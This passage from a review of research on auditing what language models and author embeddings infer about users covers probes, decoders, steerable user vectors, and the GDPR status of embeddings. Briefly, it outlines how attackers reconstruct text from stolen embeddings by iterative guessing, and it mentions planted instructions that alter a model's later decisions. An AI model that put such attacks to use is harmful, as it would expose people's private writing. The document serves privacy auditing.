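Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but always with the same three texts, and the 17-year-old's answer was a deliberately hard case. The study therefore shows that models can consistently mistake a teenager for an adult, but not how often they misjudge teenagers in general. A chatbot that makes this mistake may give a teenager advice meant for an adult, so an auditor needs to know what the model infers about a user as well as what is true of that user.

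### Whether a probe reads the user or the user's words

A model's output may not show what it has inferred about the writer, so researchers have looked for the inference in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, which include its hidden states. In an early example, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and displayed the estimates beside the conversation. Nineteen people asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version that showed the estimates, and a version that let them change the estimates and get a new answer.

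The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence about what the model infers. Garg trained a classifier only on short sequences of words from the same conversations, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-played, and their wording was meant to reveal the attribute, so a probe that detected only the words could be as accurate as one that detected the model's estimate of who the user is.

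Garg proposes to report how much of the available room above the word-based score a probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from the words alone, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. With a probe at 0.96, a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, U is 0.2. If the floor is really 0.97, U is −0.33. A small error in measuring such a high floor can therefore reverse the conclusion. For this reason, Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. The dashboard's controls allow a more direct test, which is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

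Another way around the problem is to test a probe on conversations worded differently from those it was trained on. In a separate study of true and false statements, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A word-based classifier trained on the same comparisons did no better than chance, so Garg counts the probes' accuracy as evidence that they detect something beyond wording.

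Probes for user traits have done badly on this kind of test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. On similar prompts, the probes for Llama 3.1 scored 0.99 on a measure that weights each possible value of a trait equally and has a maximum of 1. On natural conversations, scored against the model's own assumptions about the user, they scored only 0.43. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on prompts with explicit cues. A nearly perfect score on artificial prompts is therefore poor evidence that a probe will work on real users.

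### A user vector that can be changed

Holmov and colleagues also built what may be the closest equivalent of an author embedding inside a chatbot. For each conversation they

1. asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income and trust in AI, and recorded the probability it gave each option;
2. took the hidden state h at the end of the conversation and compressed it to 128 numbers, v = Ah;
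3. asked a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation, but with Bv added to its hidden state;
4. adjusted the matrices A and B until the second copy gave nearly the same probabilities.

The second copy's only access to the conversation is through the 128 numbers, so anything specific it gets right about the user must come from them. Probes on these numbers recovered the first copy's answers almost as well as probes on the full hidden state, which is 32 times as long.

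Users' vectors are mostly the same, with an average cosine of about 0.9 with the overall mean. Probes classify that mean as a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning, which is the model's default when it has little information. An auditor who gets "male" from one user's vector should therefore check whether that vector differs from the default at all.

To test whether the numbers affect the model, the team moved the vector from one value of an attribute towards another. In Llama 3.1, this changed 78% of the relevant answers to the intended value. An equally large shift along a direction computed from the full hidden states changed 21%, and a random shift changed 13%. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its training had adjusted A and B to influence these same multiple-choice answers. Moving the vector also changed answers about the other 12 attributes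 37% of the time on average. Either these edits were imprecise or the model links the attributes, for example by associating gender with income.

Editing the vector can affect more than the model's answers to questions about the user. In the team's examples, it changed the protagonist of a story and the choice of a film. In one model, changing the estimate of the user's intentions changed how often the model refused a request.

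### Beliefs that show in the answers

Asking a model to choose a user's gender from a list forces it to give an answer, even one it would never act on. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation Transluce, looks instead for revealed beliefs, the assumptions that show in a model's answers to ordinary requests. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model gives an address in Tokyo, it has assumed that the person lives in Japan.

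The team generated several answers to such questions and had another language model judge what each answer implied about the user, covering 80 attributes from gender to how often somebody exercises. In one example, the system prompt, which the chatbot receives before the user's message, includes a hint that the person exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat. The team kept an example only if the model's answers reflected the right value more strongly with the hint than without it. This left 78,964 examples for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 109,514 for one with 70 billion.

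They used these to train a decoder with a method called LatentQA. The decoder is a copy of the language model that receives activations from the original in place of text, along with a written question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" It gets only the activations from the user's message, so it can't copy the fact from the system prompt. Unlike a probe, it can answer questions about attributes that weren't in its training data.

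The most realistic test used PRISM, which pairs conversations between real people and chatbots with a survey of each person. For the smaller model, the decoder identified users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the team asked the model directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time. A linear probe trained on users' actual gender predicted that belief less well. An auditor using a probe trained on facts about users can therefore miss what the model wrongly assumes about them.

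These gains are modest, and the test was narrow. To reveal the model's belief about a user's gender, the team had it write an imaginary obituary and the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. Other requests were too biased to use. Stories about the user, for example, almost always had a female main character, whatever the user had said. The team found no suitable requests for other attributes, or for the larger model. The larger model's decoder got users' actual gender right 47% of the time, well above the 26% and 6% from two ways of asking directly, but no better than random guessing between two equally common genders.

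Such a capable decoder may also infer the user's gender itself from traces of the user's words in the activations, since it starts as a copy of the model under study. It would then tend to make the same mistakes as the original and agree with its revealed beliefs, even if the original had not yet formed a belief at that point.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the information a decoder uses also affects the model's behaviour. They adjusted the activations until the decoder's answer changed, say from "female" to "male", then put them back into the original model and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. It usually did when the decoder read all layers, but the behaviour changed much less when the decoder read only a middle layer, even though the two decoders had been about equally accurate. So a decoder can be accurate while relying on information that has little effect on the model.

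In a second check, the team changed a few dozen individual neurons that they had linked to France, India and South Korea. The decoder's answers followed the resulting changes in the model's behaviour fairly closely, although its training had included no such edits. This makes it less likely that the decoder was relying only on the user's words, which stayed the same. But the team ran both checks on invented self-descriptions full of stereotypical clues, such as a fondness for kimchi stew, rather than on the PRISM conversations. The checks therefore leave untested whether the decoder tracks the cause of a model's behaviour towards real users, whose clues are much fainter.

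### Traces of a person in a model's running memory

Some recent language models compress the earlier part of a conversation into a recurrent state, which is a fixed-size block of numbers. A service that saves this state between sessions is in effect storing a vector for the user, even if nobody intended to.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested whether a model's recurrent state contains information about a writer's personal attributes. They gave comments by 300 authors to a small Qwen model and fitted probes to 8,192 numbers from its state, less than 0.2% of the total. For authors left out of the probes' training data, the age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age of the training authors. The probes also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always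 guessing the most common answer.

The writers are synthetic, so the result shows that the state can preserve clues to age, but not how accurate a probe would be on real people, whose writing may fit their age less neatly. Garg's objection applies here too. Fu and colleagues compare the probes with guesses made without the text, not with a classifier based on the words, so the state may just preserve telltale phrases. In a separate experiment, they show that replacing the state changes the model's later decisions, but that experiment concerned instructions they had planted in the conversation, not age.

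### Measuring inferences that nobody has named

All these methods start from a list of attributes or questions, so they can miss whatever nobody thought to include. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, the essayist Gwern proposes a way to estimate how much a model infers about authors in total, an ability he calls "truesight". He would use a sparse autoencoder to turn the model's activations into sparse features, then compare the features across texts without naming any of them.

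Gwern borrows the logic from twin studies. Researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to a trait by comparing identical twins with other siblings, without knowing which genes matter, because they know how similar each kind of pair is. With texts, we know which ones share an author and which share a topic. In the simplest version, each feature's value is a sum of independent contributions from the author, the topic and chance. Suppose these contribute 2, 5 and 3 units of a feature's variance, so the total is 10. The feature should then have these correlations:

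| Pair of texts | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same author, same topic | 2 + 5 | 0.7 |
| Different authors, same topic | 5 | 0.5 |
| Same author, different topics | 2 | 0.2 |

The author's share is 0.2, which we can get from the last row or by subtracting the second row from the first. If the two answers disagree, the contributions don't simply add up, perhaps because a person's style depends on the topic. Averaging over ten texts on unrelated topics raises the author's share of the variance to 2/2.8, or 71%, because the topic and chance together then contribute only 0.8 units.

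Gwern suggests keeping the features that stay constant across a person's texts and calling them that person's "persona". One could then force the model to process one author's text with another author's persona and measure how much worse it predicts the next words. Telling the model the real author's age, sex and location should recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss would measure how much inferences that nobody has named help the model predict.

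The proposal assumes that the sparse features preserve what the model has inferred, but sparse autoencoders lose some information and their features can miss cases they should cover. It also assumes that a person stays the same from text to text, but Yadav and colleagues found that most authors' documents form several clusters, which drift over the years. Finally, it assumes that everyone writes on the same topics. If people choose their own, a lifelong interest in sailing will count as part of the author.

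A harder problem is that a constant feature need not be an inference about a person. If somebody always uses semicolons, a feature for semicolons will be active in all their texts, even if the model infers nothing from it. Comparing features would therefore overstate what the model infers. The prediction test is stricter because the model has to use the information, but it weights each inference by how much it helps to predict words. A rare illness that affects one sentence in a thousand would barely change the result, however much the person might want to keep it private.

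Gwern reports no results, and none of the studies described here carries out the full comparison. A first attempt would need many people who have each written on the same assigned topics. Wang's survey includes such a group, but it has only 21 students, who covered six topics in six genres.

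## Auditing what a system holds about a person

An audit tries to find out what a system stores about a person, and whether that person or a regulator can do anything about it. With an ordinary database, this is mostly clerical. For example, a shop's record of a customer might have the fields "age: 34", "city: Lyon" and "diabetic: yes". An auditor can read the fields, the customer can ask the shop to correct the last one if it's wrong, and the shop can delete it without changing the others.

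Each of these steps is difficult with an author embedding. An auditor can't interpret the 512 numbers without the encoder and a group of people whose attributes are known. Even with both, the auditor can only find what someone has thought to test for.

Correction is harder, since there is no field to overwrite. If a probe wrongly labels the customer as diabetic, the error may be in the probe, in which case the vector needs no correction. Or the label may come from the customer writing a lot about a diabetic child. The shop could shift the vector along the probe's direction until the label changes, but that would change the customer's other scores too. If the directions for diabetes and age have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of 0.4 along the first changes the score on the second by 0.2.

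Deleting the whole vector is easy if the shop knows where all the copies are. To delete a single fact, the shop would usually have to remove the posts that reveal it and recompute the vector, and the remaining posts may still reveal the fact. A shop that has already deleted the posts to protect privacy can't recompute the vector.

### Why a list of tested attributes is a lower bound

Probes only find attributes that somebody tests for. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* says the same of questioning a language model, where "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The model may not state what it has inferred, or nobody may have asked the right question. A large labelled dataset doesn't solve this, because a larger one might have uncovered more.

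For author embeddings we can estimate how much a list of attributes leaves out, because the rate at which a vector identifies people sets a minimum on how much information it contains. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Picking one author out of 1,024 therefore takes 10 bits. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain for somebody who guesses the author A from the vector V and is wrong with probability e:

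H(A | V) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of candidates, and h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. If the guesses are right 80% of the time, e is 0.2, h(e) is 0.72, and the second term is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. At most 2.7 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vector must have supplied at least 7.3 of the original 10.

Now suppose probes have found gender and age. Gender in two equal groups accounts for at most 1 bit, and age in four equal bands for at most 2, even if the probes are always right, so at least 4.3 bits come from something other than gender and age. Sorting the 1,024 authors by gender and age leaves groups of 128, and within such a group the vector still supplies as much information as it takes to pick one person out of about 19.

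The same calculation works for a real encoder. LUAR put the right author in its top eight for 68.9% of about 35,000 Amazon reviewers. A correct shortlist of eight leaves up to 3 bits of uncertainty, so the limit becomes

h(e) + e·log₂(N − 8) + (1 − e)·3

which is about 7.7 bits. Since log₂ 35,000 is 15.1, LUAR's vectors supplied at least 7.4 bits about who wrote the reviews, and gender and four age bands would again explain at most 3 of them.

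The unnamed bits may record nothing sensitive, only things like semicolons, double spaces or an interest in board games. With reviewers, they probably record a good deal about which products people buy. But a bit count doesn't measure harm. An illness that affects one person in a hundred accounts for only 0.08 bits on average, so 4.3 bits could encode about 50 such facts if they are independent. An auditor who had named 7.3 bits' worth of attributes still wouldn't be finished, because 7.3 is a minimum and the vector may hold more.

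Gwern expects that age, sex, location and name account for most of what a language model gains from guessing about an author, and that tens of thousands of subtler attributes account for the rest. This is a guess about predicting words, not about telling people apart.

### What leaks when vectors leave the system

Companies may restrict access to their documents but pass the vectors to a search index, a monitoring tool or an outside contractor, assuming that the vectors reveal nothing. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on hospital notes in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They gave the notes to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the task of summarising each hospital stay, and trained probes to predict the patient's hospital-recorded race from the model's hidden states. They used 20,000 training examples and 2,500 test examples, split equally among five groups, so random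 guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The team compared two vectors that a hospital might keep: the hidden state of the last token, and the average over all tokens. They also tried to remove information about race from the first one by training a small extra network to predict race from it, while adjusting the main model to make those predictions fail. The accuracy of newly trained probes on the last token then fell from about 23% to between 20% and 21%, which is close to chance, but probes on the average were still right 27% to 33% of the time. When the team applied the method directly to the average, the best result on validation data was a probe accuracy of 30.8%.

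The success on the last token was limited, because probes could recover little from that vector to begin with. It was also brief, and probe accuracy returned to about 23% after another 800 training steps. An accuracy of 32% is also too low to identify any one patient's race reliably. Still, author embeddings are commonly made by averaging over tokens, and a hospital that used such an average but tested only the last token would have declared the wrong vector safe. Liu and colleagues conclude that an audit has to test the exact vector that the system stores or passes on.

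Sometimes an attacker can also recover the text itself from a stolen vector. Liu and colleagues cite several such attacks, from Morris and others in 2023 to later ones that target multilingual encoders or need only a few examples. In one common approach, an attacker who can run the encoder guesses a text, computes its vector, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess to bring the two vectors closer.

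Recovering text from an author embedding is harder than recovering it from the vector of one sentence. An embedding of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits. The best compression of English takes very roughly one bit per character, so the embedding could hold about 8,000 characters at most, which is too few to recover ten years of posts word for word. But a name or phrase that the person repeats in every post might survive the averaging across posts. An auditor can test for this by planting made-up names in some posts, computing the embeddings and trying to recover the names.

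### Why an attribute is hard to delete

If author vectors reveal sensitive information, one remedy is to remove that information and keep the rest. LEACE, a well-known tool for this, makes the smallest linear edit that gives every group the same average vector, so a linear probe can no longer use the vectors to predict a person's group.

But groups with equal averages can still differ. In the earlier example, the patients write about themselves either far more or far less than other people do. If half the patients are at each extreme, LEACE would change nothing, and a nonlinear probe would still pick out every patient.

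Liu and colleagues report something similar for the last-token vector. After they removed the directions most related to race, a linear probe was right 20.5% of the time and a nonlinear one 21.2%. They take the second figure as a sign that some information about race remains, but with 2,500 test examples the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so that figure could easily be due to chance. The reason to distrust linear removal is mathematical, and this experiment adds little evidence.

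A more basic problem is that author embeddings are trained to identify people, and anyone who can identify a person can look up other facts about them. Suppose an attacker has other texts by all 1,024 candidates and knows their genders. If the vectors let the attacker name the right author 80% of the time, they also get the gender right at least 80% of the time, and about 90% if the wrong guesses are split evenly between men and women.

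Conversely, if half the candidates are women and a vector contains no information about gender, any guess at the author has only an even chance of getting the gender right, so nobody could name the right author more than half the time. If 80% of the authors in this group can be identified, then gender has not been completely removed. Removal can still protect people whom the attacker has no means of looking up.

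A study of other biometric systems gives some idea of how this turns out in practice. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, examined systems that recognise people by voice, eye movements, gait, or the rhythm of their typing. None of them uses what people write, but their vectors serve the same purpose as author embeddings. The researchers trained probes for gender and then tried four removal methods. These are some of the results, before and after removal:

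| Vectors | Method | Gender probe correct | Equal error rate for identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN | adversarial network | 86% → 52% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| Voice, WavLM | adversarial network | 95% → 57% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Typing and phone movement | deleting directions | 64% → 55% | 12% → 45% |
| Typing only | adversarial network | 62% → 50% | 15% → 16% |

The voice vectors revealed the most, but the information was also easiest to remove from them. Khan and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the information matters more than the amount, and that removal is harder in typing vectors because gender and identity are entangled in them. That seems too strong, because the last row of the table, which comes from their own typing data, shows a removal with almost no loss. They also infer the arrangement from how well removal worked, without measuring it separately. A safer conclusion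 is that nobody can predict the result of removal without trying it. In one eye-movement system, a removal method raised the probe's accuracy from 57% to 79%.

Even in the voice results, the cleaning hides a speaker's gender only from people who have no labelled recording of that speaker. The cleaned system still recognises its users, so anyone who has such a recording can match it to the speaker and learn their gender from the label.

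### Whether an author embedding is personal data

In the European Union, people's rights over such a vector depend largely on whether it counts as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The most detailed official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, adopted in July for public consultation. The draft's test is whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable.

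Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect on them. It identifies them, even without a name, if it distinguishes them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A vector that a website stores under a user's account and uses to choose what that user sees easily meets both conditions.

For vectors without an account attached, the EDPB proposes three criteria. Data that meet all of them can safely count as anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis:

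- **No Record Isolation.** No combination of values is unique to one person. A list of 512 decimal numbers nearly always is.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect the record to other data about the same person. Author encoders exist to make such connections.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that affects their rights or interests and doesn't just follow from facts about people in general.

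Embeddings can identify people even when the encoder was not trained to do so. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tested five encoders of brain scans, none trained to recognise patients. With the least private encoder, the nearest other scan belonged to the same patient up to 99% of the time in a group of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in a group of 150.

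For the third criterion, the EDPB suggests a test that suits opaque systems. The auditor produces the data with and without one person's record and checks whether the inference still works without it. The test is trivial for a person's own vector, which doesn't exist without the record, but more useful for a released average or the encoder itself. Suppose a forum's average vector suggests that Anna, a member, is about 30. If it still does after the auditor leaves out her posts, the inference comes from the rest of the forum, not from Anna's data.

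Whether vectors count as personal data can also depend on who holds them. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), case C-413/23 P, an EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The Court held that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them, but that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. It also held that the agency's duty to disclose the recipients of the comments depended on whether the agency could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling applied a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* notes that the Court wants the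 same concepts interpreted the same way under the GDPR.

The ruling concerned comments, not vectors computed from them, but the same reasoning might make author embeddings anonymous data for a contractor who has neither the encoder nor any other texts by these people, though not for the company that sent them. That argument is weak if anybody can download the encoder. The EDPB adds that a contractual promise not to identify people doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and that AI agents are likely to make re-identification cheaper.

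### Sensitive inferences and the right to an explanation

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, political views, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice extended these rules to data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the example in that case was a spouse's name, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

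Predicting an illness from a vector is also a deduction, so on a literal reading almost any author embedding could be special category data. But a spouse's name supports a much firmer conclusion than a probe whose flags are right 17% of the time, as in the earlier example, and it's unclear how reliable a deduction has to be before these rules apply. A cautious operator will assume the rules apply once a probe works clearly better than chance.

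People can also ask for a copy of their data, and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025, case C-203/22), a telephone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight.

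*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of its judgment, reports that a company must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

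For author embeddings, this means a copy of the 512 numbers doesn't explain a decision, and neither would a plausible description that doesn't match what the system did. The Court's suggestion about different data is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to interpret individual coordinates. A lender could recompute the vector without a customer's posts about gambling and tell the customer whether the decision would have changed.

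The encoder's weights may also retain information about the people in its training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board found that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as Varytimidou reports in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. Regulators have to decide case by case, and according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, they should consider how likely it is that somebody could extract data from the model. The decision would be easy for an embedding table with a row for each user, and probably also for a model that can name the author of an unpublished text.

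These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council was then due to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the definition described here remains in force in December 2026.

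### Does an audit need readable features?

The best argument for readable features is that people need them to contest decisions. A customer refused a loan can dispute "missed two payments in March" but not "coordinate 37: −0.12". Readable features may also help an auditor notice something nobody would have thought to test. However, Gram2Vec, whose scores anyone can check by counting, made nearly twice as many errors as LUAR, and LISA's feature names often didn't match the texts.

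Others would say that only a system's behaviour matters, since a vector that never affects a decision harms nobody. An auditor can edit people's texts to change the clues to an attribute, recompute the vectors and count how many decisions change, without inspecting the model's internals. This test also avoids false alarms about attributes that a probe can decode but the system doesn't use.

Such tests cover only the edits that somebody tried. If 300 edits change no decisions, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 people in a service with a million users. A stored vector also has no behaviour to test, and a future owner of the company can train a probe on it for any purpose.

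Tests of the vectors and tests of the output can also disagree. In the hospital study, treatment brought predictions of race from the last-token vector close to chance, but a classifier could still predict race from the finished summaries 29.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% without treatment. The figure was 29.8% for summaries written by people, so the model seems to have passed on clues already in the doctors' writing.

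Behavioural tests seem sufficient for a system that has one fixed task, keeps its vectors internal and deletes them on request. If the vectors leave the system or are stored for later uses, an auditor also needs probes and linkage tests, but these don't require readable coordinates either. The case for readable features is strongest when the system makes decisions that people have a right to contest. Even then, showing people which of their posts affected the result may be more useful than giving them a list of named features.

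### An audit in order

1. Record exactly which vectors are under audit: the version of the encoder, the layer, the averaging and scaling, the texts and dates that went in, and everyone who receives a copy.
2. Before any testing, write down which attributes matter, who might misuse the vectors, and what other texts and labels those people could obtain.
3. Measure linkage. Take other texts by the same people, count how often the encoder finds the right author, and calculate the minimum number of bits.
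4. Test each attribute with a linear and a nonlinear probe, using the baselines and controls described earlier, on people who weren't in the training data.
5. Look for attributes that the list missed, by naming features or regions with one half of the people and testing those names on the other half.
6. Edit or remove the texts that reveal an attribute, recompute the vectors and count how many of the system's decisions change.
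7. Try to recover text from the vectors, including planted names.
8. If the operator removes an attribute, repeat steps 3 to 7 on the treated vectors with newly trained probes.
9. For a person who asks about their own vector, list the texts behind it, give the probability that each inference is correct at the attribute's real frequency, and show which posts would change the result.

The audit report should include everything from the first two steps, because its results apply only to those vectors and those attackers. For each attribute, it should give the number of people, the source of their labels, the score with its margin of error, and the score from word counts alone on the same texts. It should report separately whether a probe can decode the attribute and whether the system's decisions depend on it. It should list the untested attributes alongside the minimum number of bits that the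 tested attributes can't explain.

An audit also needs a date, because people's writing changes over time. Re-identification tends to get easier too, so the EDPB advises holders of anonymised data to reassess it periodically. The EDPB warns against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

A positive finding might read, "Among 400 forum members who stated their native language, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for word counts. Removing posts about migration lowered the probe's AUC to 0.66 and changed 2% of recommendations." Negative findings need more care, because no audit can show that an embedding contains no health data. A negative finding might read, "We probed only for diabetes and depression, and detected neither. The probes would probably have detected either one at an AUC of 0.60 or more in this group."
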